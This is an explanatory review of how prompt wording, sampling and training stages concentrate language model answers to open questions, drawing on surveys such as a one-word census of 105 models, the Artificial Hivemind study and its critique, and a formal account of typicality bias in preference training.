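# How the wording of a prompt changes language model answers to open questions

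## How a prompt becomes an answer, and what makes a question open

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many prompts have no single right answer, yet the replies tend to be alike. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models from more than twenty developers the prompt "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers, although hundreds of other familiar trees would have been equally good answers.

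Changing a few words can also undo or create this kind of agreement. In the same survey, "diamond" made up only 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when Parikh asked 44 of the models for a precious stone instead. Both effects come from how a model turns a prompt into probabilities.

### Open questions

An open question has several defensible answers and no single correct one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a similar definition to sort 37,426 short English requests that users had sent to GPT-4. A model labelled 26,070 of them (about 70%) as open-ended and 8,817 as closed.

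Some open questions call for an arbitrary choice. If the prompt is "Name a tree", every tree is a correct answer and none is better than another. Other questions are matters of taste. People have reasons for their favourite animal, but nobody is mistaken in preferring otters. A third kind asks for a contested judgement, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre or whether free will is compatible with determinism. People on each side of these questions think the other side is mistaken, and both sides include informed people. The boundaries between these kinds of question are not sharp. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) arranged eight types of task by how far anyone can verify an answer, from "Name one Spanish-speaking country" to advice about a Mother's Day gift, and they treat verifiability as a spectrum.

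Language models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of their answers that match a key. If a prompt asks for the name of a tree, the key would contain every tree, so a model that always answers "oak" and a model that names many different trees would both get full marks. Questions of taste have no key. To write one for a contested judgement, someone would first have to settle the dispute, and the score would then measure agreement with that person. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes. They got Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 others. Every answer was correct, so accuracy did not reveal the lack of variety.

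One can measure the spread of the answers. The most common answer is the favoured answer (statisticians call it the mode), and its fraction of all answers is the modal share. Convergence is the concentration of answers on one or a few options. It can occur within one model or across many, and a figure pooled across models does not distinguish the two. A pooled share of 95% "oak" could mean that every model answered "oak" about 95% of the time, or that 100 models always did and five never did.

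### From probabilities to one reply

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The scores depend on everything in the model's input at that moment, which may include the developer's hidden instructions, the earlier conversation and documents that the system has fetched, as well as the user's own words and the part of the reply that already exists. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities:

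p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), with the sum running over all tokens j

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the system samples from the probable tokens. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

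| Token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (score 2.5) | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Second (score 1.35) | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Third (score 1.0) | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Fourth (score −1.0) | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

At a temperature of zero, the system by convention always picks the highest-scoring token. The order of the tokens is the same in every column. A higher temperature makes a model less repetitive, but when the answer depends on a single token, it cannot make a different answer the most likely one. That requires different scores, which a fixed model produces only if the input changes.

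Researchers cannot always control the temperature setting. When Parikh requested temperature zero, answers from 47 of the 105 models as served varied as much as before, including those from every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Hydari and Iqbal list other sources of variation outside the sampling step, such as how a provider batches requests on its hardware.

For an open question, what matters is the probability of an answer, and a model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Oak", "An oak." and "I'd go with oak". Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, therefore group strings by meaning and treat each group as one answer. The resulting distribution over answers is specific to one model and one prompt. A single reply is one draw from this distribution and reveals little about it. Eight draws reveal more. A model with probability 0.6 on "oak"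 would produce eight oaks in a row less than 2% of the time, while a model with probability 0.95 would do so about two times in three.

### The stages of training

The scores come from training. In the first stage, called pre-training, developers train a network to predict the next token in a huge body of text (trillions of tokens in recent models), much of it from the web, as *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes. The result is a base model, which continues text. After "Name a tree." it might well add "Name a flower. Name a river.", as if it were completing a worksheet.

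Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers train the model further on example requests paired with suitable replies, and it starts to answer requests instead of only continuing their text.

In preference training, people compare or rate different replies, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Often a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' judgments and then replaces them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups both stages under post-training, along with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, summarises the stages by saying that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment. A program can't check whether a favourite animal is correct, so verifiable rewards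 can affect such answers only indirectly. Researchers disagree about which stage does most to concentrate answers on a few choices.

### Readings of a question

"Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the film of 1967 and Scarlett Johansson for that of 2016. Tang and colleagues use it to show how one string of words can hold two questions. A way of taking a question is a reading, and the answer distribution is an average over readings:

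P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | reading) × P(reading | prompt), with the sum running over all readings

The first factor is the probability of the answer given a particular reading. The second is the weight of that reading given the prompt.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights can do. Suppose the prompt is "What is the best animal?" and the answer of interest is "dog". Under reading 1 the question is about pets, and "dog" has probability 0.8. Under reading 2 it is about the whole animal kingdom, and "dog" has probability 0.1. If the bare question gives the readings weights of 0.9 and 0.1, then

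P(dog) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

Now the user adds that she has just spent a week filming wildlife, and the weights move to 0.2 and 0.8:

P(dog) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24

The model and its answer probabilities under each reading are unchanged, yet "dog" has lost two thirds of its probability. It may also lose first place. If "octopus" has probability 0.05 under reading 1 and 0.6 under reading 2, it rises from about 0.11 to 0.49 and becomes the most likely answer. With only these two readings, however, changing the weights on the readings cannot take "dog" above 0.8 or below 0.1. If an added sentence pushed it to 0.99, something besides those weights must have changed.

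An earlier version of this idea appears in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which modelled a pre-trained network as implicitly inferring a hidden concept from its prompt. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) described ambiguity as "a latent distribution over interpretations". *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) states the identity in the form above, with the user's unobserved intent as the reading.

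That form assumes, as Vashurin and colleagues state, that once the reading is known, the wording of the prompt has no further effect on the answer. Probability theory alone guarantees only the weaker version, in which the first factor is P(answer | reading, prompt). Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) use the weaker version in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and it is safer for language models. The word "octopus" in a prompt might make "octopus" more likely in the reply under every reading, simply through repetition. Nobody observes the readings directly, either, so it is always possible to invent one afterwards that fits a changed answer. The identity is probably best treated as a way to separate two things that added words might change, the weights of the readings and the answers within them. Experiments are needed to find out which one changed.

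It also separates two reasons why answers vary. "Recommend me a good book", an example from Kirsten and colleagues, leaves out the reader's age, interests and language, and sensible answers would vary much less if the user supplied these details. "Name a tree" leaves hardly any doubt about what the user wants but still has hundreds of good answers. Vashurin and colleagues measure these two sources of variation separately. In the invented example, if answers are sorted only into "dog" and everything else, the bare question has an uncertainty of 0.84 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. Knowing which reading the user intended would remove 0.14 bits on average, leaving 0.70.

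There is some evidence that the part due to readings reflects how unclear a question is. Vashurin and colleagues estimated this part from clarified versions of each question. One set had 1,000 questions, each in an intact and a damaged, underspecified form. The estimate was higher for a damaged question than for an intact one in 77 to 79% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. On questions that were ambiguous to begin with, the figure fell to between 60 and 67%. That is a modest result, and all the questions were factual.

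Hu and colleagues studied what happens when a model adopts the wrong reading of a prompt. In one example, a user says the car wash is only 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. They suggest that training text so often pairs short distances with advice to walk that the distance outweighs the need to bring the car. Across 500 everyday questions with similar traps, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The explanation is an interpretation of the models' behaviour, since nobody examined the cues' effects inside the network. A bias towards the familiar reading causes a visible mistake in the car wash example, but on an open question it would produce a defensible answer, so no single reply would reveal it.

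### Ways of specifying a prompt

Prompt specification is what a prompt fixes beyond the bare question, and the default answer is the favoured answer when the prompt adds nothing. TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026) illustrates both. Mikah Sargent, the presenter, opened five fresh ChatGPT chats and asked each for a short text cancelling dinner with a friend. The replies were nearly the same, and two matched word for word. He then added to the prompt that work had run late and that Thursday would suit, along with a few instructions on style, and all three new replies included the reason and the day. So few chats are weak evidence, but larger experiments follow the same procedure of holding the model fixed, changing the prompt and comparing the answers.

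The additions can be of quite different sorts. For the question "Should cities charge drivers to enter the centre?" they might look like this:

| Specification | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded category or frame | "Should drivers pay for the congestion they cause?" | A new description of the matter, with no new answer in it |
| Named option | "One proposal is a daily charge of ten pounds." | A candidate answer |
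| The user's own leaning | "I think a charge would be unfair." | A candidate answer, and a sign of what the user believes |
| Named person to imitate | "Answer as Margaret Thatcher would have." | A question about that person's views |
| Language | The same question in Japanese | Different words for the same question |

Rewording the category is the cleanest test of whether the weight a model gives each reading of a prompt affects its answers. Neither "gemstone" nor "precious stone" names "diamond", so copying cannot explain why the share of the most common answer rose so steeply with "precious stone". When a prompt names an option, an increase in that answer could come from repetition as easily as from persuasion. Saying that the user leans toward the option adds a social cue, so an experiment on flattery needs a comparison prompt that names the same option without attributing it to the user.

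Asking a model to answer as a particular person turns a contested judgement partly into a factual question about that person. Thatcher, for example, left a long record of speeches and policies, so some answers given in her name would be wrong. Competent imitation can require a different answer, so a change under such an instruction is weak evidence about how stable the model's default answer is.

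Language is harder to classify. A translation is supposed to keep the question the same, but it replaces every token, and the Japanese text in the training data is not a translation of the English text. The prompt's language also hints at where the user lives. A model may interpret a question about charging drivers as being about London in English and Tokyo in Japanese, so even a perfect translation could change how it reads the question.

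## Surveys of what models answer when the prompt leaves the choice open

Measuring how much added words change an answer requires knowing what models answer without them. Researchers have collected these default answers as single words, paragraphs and replies to philosophical questionnaires. Single words are the easiest to count and give the clearest evidence that answers converge.

### The One-Word Census

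The 96 prompts in Parikh's survey cover everyday categories (such as colours, cheeses and tools), kinds of people (such as painters and inventors), and a few abstractions and brands. Each prompt asks for one word, and all have the form "Name a tree" except "Pick a word". Each of the eight runs per model was a new conversation with no system prompt (standing instructions a developer can place before the user's text) and a requested temperature of 1.0. A few models became unavailable on the service before the survey was complete. The remaining runs produced 78,348 usable answers, most of them in September and early October 2026.

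A program converts each reply to lower case, removes punctuation, keeps the final word, and merges plurals and spelling variants. Two answers count as the same if the results match exactly, so nobody has to judge how similar they are.

Each model gets a score, its surprisal, from a comparison of its answers with those of all the other models:

surprisal(a) = −log₂ [ (count(a) + 1) / (N + V) ]

Here count(a) is how often the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of their answers in the category, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. As an invented example, suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to "Name a tree", of which 790 were "oak" and 3 were "maple", with 12 different answers in all. Then "oak" scores −log₂(791/844), or 0.09 bits, and "maple" scores −log₂(4/844), or 7.7 bits. A model that answered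 "oak" seven times and "maple" once would average about 1.0 bits. A model's overall score is the mean over all its answers in all categories. One extra bit means the answers are, on average, half as probable among the other models.

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. The Sahara made up 99% of replies for deserts, quartz 98% for minerals, and the hammer 95% for tools. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of replies. Answers varied more in categories without an obvious best example. Honesty was the most common virtue with only 23% of replies, and the most common country had 31%.

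When prompted with "Pick a word", the models answered "serendipity" 372 times out of 816 (46%). "Apple" came second with 44 answers, and the models gave 122 different words in all.

The concentration is stronger among the 87 models from major American and Chinese labs and from enterprise vendors than among the remaining 18, so small or unusual models do not cause it. The favoured answer had a mean share of 64% in the first group and 56% in the second. The share for "serendipity" rose to 49% in the first group. The two groups had the same favoured answer in 82 of the 96 categories.

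When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same second choice. Tesla made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison, mustard 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and mango 77% of the fruits other than apple.

### Word frequency and the one-word limit

Parikh tested whether models favour certain answers simply because the words are common, and found that the favoured answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. The test used a lexicon of word frequencies and counted only words that at least one model had given as an answer. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", but models asked for a vegetable answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" only 4 times in 828. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. The favoured answer had a mean share of 63%, compared with the 12% expected if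 models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency.

Within a category, more common words still tended to receive more answers (the mean rank correlation was 0.30, and it was positive in 82 of 95 categories). Common words are probably more available as answers, but that doesn't explain which one is given most often or by how much. The test also used how common a word is overall, rather than how often it appears in text as an example of its category. "Oak" may well be the most frequent example of a tree. In Parikh's tests on partly trained models, the largest shift towards the common answers came during supervised fine-tuning.

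The instruction to use one word could have produced the agreement, so Parikh repeated the prompts without it and recorded the first definite answer in each reply. The results changed little for most categories with a strong favourite. In this comparison, "oak" made up 94% of the one-word replies and 95% of the unrestricted ones, "apple" 83% and 84%, and "rose" 93% and 85%.

Names of people were the exception. When asked for a painter in one word, models answered "Picasso" 59% of the time, but in free replies they most often named Vincent van Gogh first. The one-word limit seems to favour people known by a single name, so the census's results for painters, and for other categories whose answers are names, partly reflect the format. Removing the limit also changed how models ranked on distinctiveness. The rank correlation between their one-word and free-reply scores was only 0.58, so the pooled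 favourites depend less on the format than any one model's position in the table does.

### Differences between models, and the effect of reasoning

Scores ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Thirty-two percent of Phi-4's answers were unique to it. Some of these were good, such as "chrysanthemum" for a flower, and some were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Models that outside developers had retrained, often to give them a particular character, averaged 2.50 bits. Leading American models averaged 1.54 and Chinese ones 1.59, which suggests that the country of origin matters little for prompts in English.

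A high score can mean that a model has stable but unusual default answers, or that its answers are scattered. Claude Fable 5 has stable defaults, answering "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit in all eight runs. WizardLM-2, one of the retrained models, scored 3.04 because its answers were scattered. At temperature zero its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of any model, because its most probable answers were the conventional ones.

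Related models also share some of their unusual answers. For 56 of the 93 models that had a relative in the survey, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family. Parikh's simulation, which kept each model's general tendency to give uncommon answers, predicted about 43 such models.

The evidence that models become more alike with every release is mixed. OpenAI's scores fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google's fell from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Grok and Qwen also became more conventional. Claude models did too until the fifth generation, when several scores rose again (Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98). Across six developers, the correlation between release order and score was −0.27. It shrank to −0.12 when Parikh compared only models of the same size class, and chance could easily produce a value that small.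 DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model but scored 1.61 and 3.23, so later training can change a model's score a lot in either direction.

Reasoning had a more consistent effect. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Parikh could switch this off for 25 of them. Their mean score was 1.54 bits with reasoning on and 2.10 with it off, and 22 of the 25 were more conventional with it on. The difference of 0.56 bits means that reasoning made the answers about one and a half times as probable among the other models. The reason is unclear, but one guess is that a model that considers several trees before naming one settles on the most typical.

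### Comparison with people

People also have favourite examples, so a 95% share for "oak" is only remarkable if people's answers vary more. Parikh could check this for 20 categories against norms published in 2004, for which American undergraduates listed members of each category. The comparison uses the first item each student wrote. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of model answers and 36% of human first responses, and model answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

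| Answer | Share of model answers | Share of human first responses |
|---|---|---|
| Oak (tree) | 95% | 31% |
| Orange (fruit) | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato (vegetable) | 0.2% | 11% |
| Doctor (occupation) | 32% | 33% |
| United States (country) | 0.2% | 66% |

The last row is one of the two exceptions. The students converged because they lived in the same country, while models, which have no home country, spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. "Tomato" is understandable because a tomato is botanically a fruit, but "orange" has no such explanation.

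The model figures pool eight answers per model, but each student contributed only one first response. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% for people, so most of the agreement in these categories is between different models rather than among one model's repeated answers. The effective number of answers, which gives little weight to rare ones, was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Still, 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one student also gave.

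The exact size of the gap is unreliable for several reasons. The students' answers were the first items in a list, while the models gave only one answer. In six of the categories, the norms were worded differently from the models' prompts, so Parikh used a rerun with the norms' original wording on 44 of the models. The 20 categories have unusually obvious examples, since the models' figure for them is 69%, compared with a median of 58% over all 96 categories. The students were also a narrow group from one country about two decades ago. A broader population would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

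### Longer answers: Artificial Hivemind

Exact matching works poorly for paragraphs because two versions of one idea rarely share every word, so Jiang and colleagues measured similarity of meaning. They took 100 requests from their collection that people had confirmed to be open-ended, and sampled 50 replies to each from more than 70 models. They reported results for 25 of those models in detail. Their paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

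The measure relies on sentence embeddings. A separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related content get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts u and v is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score close to 0.

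When a model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity of its replies exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the questions. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies and countries, averaged 0.81. Replies drawn at random from the whole collection, which mostly answer different questions, had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

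Some of the overlap was word for word. Two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a set of iPhone cases. For each question, Jiang and colleagues also picked the 50 most similar replies among the 1,250 from the 25 main models. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had a distinctive way of answering.

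The study also collected 31,250 human judgments of the replies' quality, with 25 people rating each reply or pair of replies. Raters often disagreed about which of two replies was better. Scores from reward models and other automated judges matched the average human rating less closely when people found the replies about equally good or disagreed with one another. Automated judges thus tend to give different scores to answers that people as a group consider comparable.

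### The dispute over the comparison baseline

Whether a similarity of 0.8 indicates convergence depends on how similar the replies would be if models did not converge. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that Jiang and colleagues had chosen a baseline that was too easy to exceed. That baseline could pair an introduction to an invented religion with an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Such a pair shares neither topic nor vocabulary and has a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible replies to the same question would score higher, whoever wrote them.

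Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, the similarity between two replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas. They obtained replies from 43 of the original models and grouped them by idea in two ways. For 50 prompts, an algorithm clustered the replies' embeddings. For 15 prompts, a language model, Claude Fable 5, read the replies and labelled the main idea of each. The median similarity between replies with different ideas was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labelling.

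| Pairs of replies to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two replies from one model (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |

Between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas pass the threshold of 0.8, so a score above it cannot establish that two replies make the same point. But pairs in the first row pass it two to three times as often, and this excess is the part of the effect that remains under the stricter test. Jiang and colleagues obtained the first-row figures in a second run, using a sampling method designed to increase variety. They report that repetition was at least as strong with ordinary sampling.

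The stricter baseline may be too strict because it consists of replies written by models. If all models share a way of writing about a topic, that style raises the baseline and hides some of the convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no sign that a model keeps its own style across prompts. Replies to different prompts scored 0.111 when they came from one model and 0.109 when they came from two. The researchers could not rule out a shared style within a topic, because that would require replies from people to the same prompts, which neither group has.

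The count of eight models among the 50 closest replies has a similar weakness, because no one knows what the count would be for 25 independent human writers. It would be 1 if the models never overlapped, and about 22 if nothing in the replies showed which model wrote them.

### Time as a river

Jiang and colleagues illustrated their finding with 25 models' replies to a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the embeddings of the replies in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

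Schaeffer and colleagues made the same request to 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 record what each of the 750 replies compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies offered several metaphors. When they applied the same procedure to 2,150 replies from the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Those replies had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with no sizable second cluster. This was not visible in the two-dimensional plot, since in the newer replies two dimensions captured at most 41% of the variation for any of the twelve topics tested.

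The correction makes this a stronger example of a favoured answer. A single idea appeared in 80 to 90% of replies from dozens of models, a count that does not depend on embeddings or a threshold. Most of the variety came from replies that listed several metaphors. Of the 617 replies that gave only one, 85.1% used the river.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried eleven other topics, including love, silence and food, but a model's replies were more alike about time than about any other topic. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for about 48% of the replies that the labelling model could classify. That is close to the share of "serendipity" in the census and well below the river's share.

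The river has also been a familiar metaphor for time since Heraclitus, so perhaps most people would write it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, paying people online for metaphors, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline.

### Choosing which facts to mention

Even a factual question leaves a model a choice when the answer has room for only some of the relevant facts. A short account of the Berlin Wall can accurately focus on its construction, the escapes or its fall. Kirsten and colleagues use the term epistemic diversity for the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model offers its users. The largest attempt to measure something similar is *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen.

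They put 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. Another model broke the 1.7 million replies into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other. The diversity score for a topic is the exponential of the entropy of these groups:

D = exp( −Σ p(i) ln p(i) )

where p(i) is the share of claims that fall in group i. If four claims are equally common, D is 4. If one of the four has 97% and the others 1% each, D is about 1.2. The score therefore behaves like a count of claims in which rare ones hardly matter. Larger samples uncover more rare claims, so Wright and colleagues trimmed the samples from different models until each covered the same estimated fraction of what its source would eventually produce.

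As a rough human baseline, this study used the first 40 web pages that Google returned for the name of each topic. Every model was less diverse than the pages. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621 against 3,110 for the pages, which makes the pages 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reversed the comparison and described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but on the same numbers it is about 16% less varied. The true gap is probably larger than either figure, because the sample of web pages was often too small to match the models' coverage.

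The comparison is between one model, asked in 200 ways, and pages by dozens of authors, so some gap is to be expected. The gap matters most if people ask a chatbot where they would once have read several pages. Diversity rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen, and models that could draw on search results scored about 70% higher for diversity than the same models without them. Large models were less diverse than small ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same claims, though they did not test this.

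The narrowing was uneven across countries. For topics tied to eight countries, the researchers compared the models' English replies with Wikipedia pages in English and in the local language. The replies reflected the English pages significantly more for five countries, and there was no significant difference for the other three.

### Contested judgements

When models agree on a question that divides informed people, they are taking a side. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey recorded the positions of about 1,800 philosophers on questions that divide the profession. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, put the same survey to a range of leading models. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with each other where philosophers disagree, including models such as Claude and Grok, whose makers present them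 as ideologically different. For instance, they favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, and many of their positions resembled those common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation.

Freeborn is cautious about calling these positions beliefs, since a model may be playing a role suggested by the prompt and may change its answers under pressure in a conversation. The university's account is qualitative, so it doesn't establish whether different models' answers about ethics are as similar as their answers about trees.

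Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, asked eight models from six labs 42 questions about human nature, knowledge, morality and the structure of reality. They used no system prompt and asked each model every question ten times. The questions offered 119 positions. On about half of these, the models were unanimous in every repetition, either all choosing the position or all rejecting it. This figure includes positions that no model ever chose, so the share of questions with a unanimous answer may be lower.

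All eight models described society as unjust, favoured harmony with nature, and were optimistic about whether life is worth living. They disagreed about whether morality has a transcendent source, whether tradition is a source of knowledge, and whether the group should come before the individual. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, the two Chinese models, put the group first. Local training data or local policy may explain this, but with two models it could also be chance.

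No human results exist for those 42 questions, but Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the models with 5,171 adults on a shorter questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The models scored below the human average on all four scales and differed less from one another than people do.

Models agree less when a question asks what to do for a particular user. Philosophy Bench, a test by Benedict Brady, puts models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a sales executive who demands confidential customer data before a deadline. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Claude refuses tasks rather than lie, while Grok carries out almost anything users request. Three language models graded the answers by majority vote, so the exact scores depend on their judgment, but a refusal is easy to recognise. Developers train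 their models on when to refuse, and their policies differ, but few developers are likely to have a policy on free will. Models may therefore agree most on questions that no developer thought about, though nobody has tested this directly.

### What a default answer leaves open

Default answers are stable enough to serve as a starting point for experiments. Parikh compared answers from 41 models in July 2026 with their answers in September and October. The favoured answer changed in only 2 of the 31 categories, from "sapphire" to "diamond" for gemstones and from "ant" to "butterfly" for insects. The distribution of answers differed barely more between the two periods than between two random halves of the same data.

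A survey provides less evidence than its number of models suggests, though. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that their eight models are not independent, because they share training data and methods. The same applies to the 105 models in the census, 16 of which are GPT models. Their agreement is good evidence about what users of current chatbots will encounter, but it amounts to far fewer than 105 separate cases as evidence about what language models must be like.

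Counting answers also doesn't show why one is the most common. Models may answer "oak" to "Name a tree" because they take the prompt to mean "name a typical tree", in which case "oak" is close to correct. Or they may favor "oak" however they interpret the prompt. Asking for a tree to plant beside a pond would help distinguish these explanations. If the first is right, models should answer "willow" or "alder". If the second is right, they should still often answer "oak", even though oaks do poorly in standing water.

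## Why training concentrates answers: theory and experiments on training stages

Web text mentions hundreds of trees, but a trained chatbot asked to name one gives most of the probability to a single answer, such as "oak", even though no developer intends this. Researchers have proposed causes at every stage of training, and the most explicit theory concerns preference training.

### Typicality bias

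Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this also holds for the people who rate chatbot replies. Raters slightly favour the more conventional of two equally good replies, and a reward model trained on their ratings learns the same preference. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

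To put the idea into a formula, they need a measure of how conventional a reply is. They use its log-probability under the base model, because that model learned to predict a huge body of ordinary text. The reward for a reply y is then

r(y) = u(y) + α log p₀(y)

Here u(y) is the reply's true quality, p₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, raters judge replies by quality alone.

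Preference training does not simply maximise this reward. A model trained that way could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual objective is to maximise

average of r(y) − β × KL(p, p₀)

where p is the distribution of the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log [p(y) / p₀(y)] over the replies that the model in training gives. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The distribution that maximises the objective has a known form:

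p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values on the right still need rescaling to add up to 1. Training multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Substituting the biased reward, and using the fact that exp(c log p) equals p to the power c, gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp( u(y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good replies, the quality factor is the same and cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Each reply's trained probability is then proportional to its base probability raised to the power γ, which exceeds 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias.

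To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a base model spreads its answers to "Name a tree" over four equally good trees, and γ is 3 (that is, α is twice β).

| Answer | Base share | Share cubed | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 40% | 0.064 | 64% |
| Maple | 30% | 0.027 | 27% |
| Pine | 20% | 0.008 | 8% |
| Willow | 10% | 0.001 | 1% |

The order of the trees stays the same, but oak's lead over willow grows from 4:1 to 64:1. For one-token answers, sampling the base model at a temperature of one third would give the same probabilities. Because γ depends on α/β, the same small bias has a larger effect when the penalty is weaker.

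The theory can also explain why models from different companies agree. Their base models learn from overlapping web text, so "oak" may be modestly more likely than other answers in all of them. Raising each model's distribution to a power would then make "oak" almost the only answer any of them gives, even if no rater particularly liked oaks.

### Estimates of the bias

To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. The reply with the higher log-probability per token, according to a large base model, tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A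 reply one standard deviation above average in relative typicality was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than a reply one standard deviation below. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

A simpler version of the test covered four other preference datasets, with 2,500 pairs from each and five smaller base models. The preferred reply was the more probable one under the base model in 52 to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 labeled one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, where the figure was 57 to 60%. So a model acting as a rater can have the same bias toward more probable text as people do.

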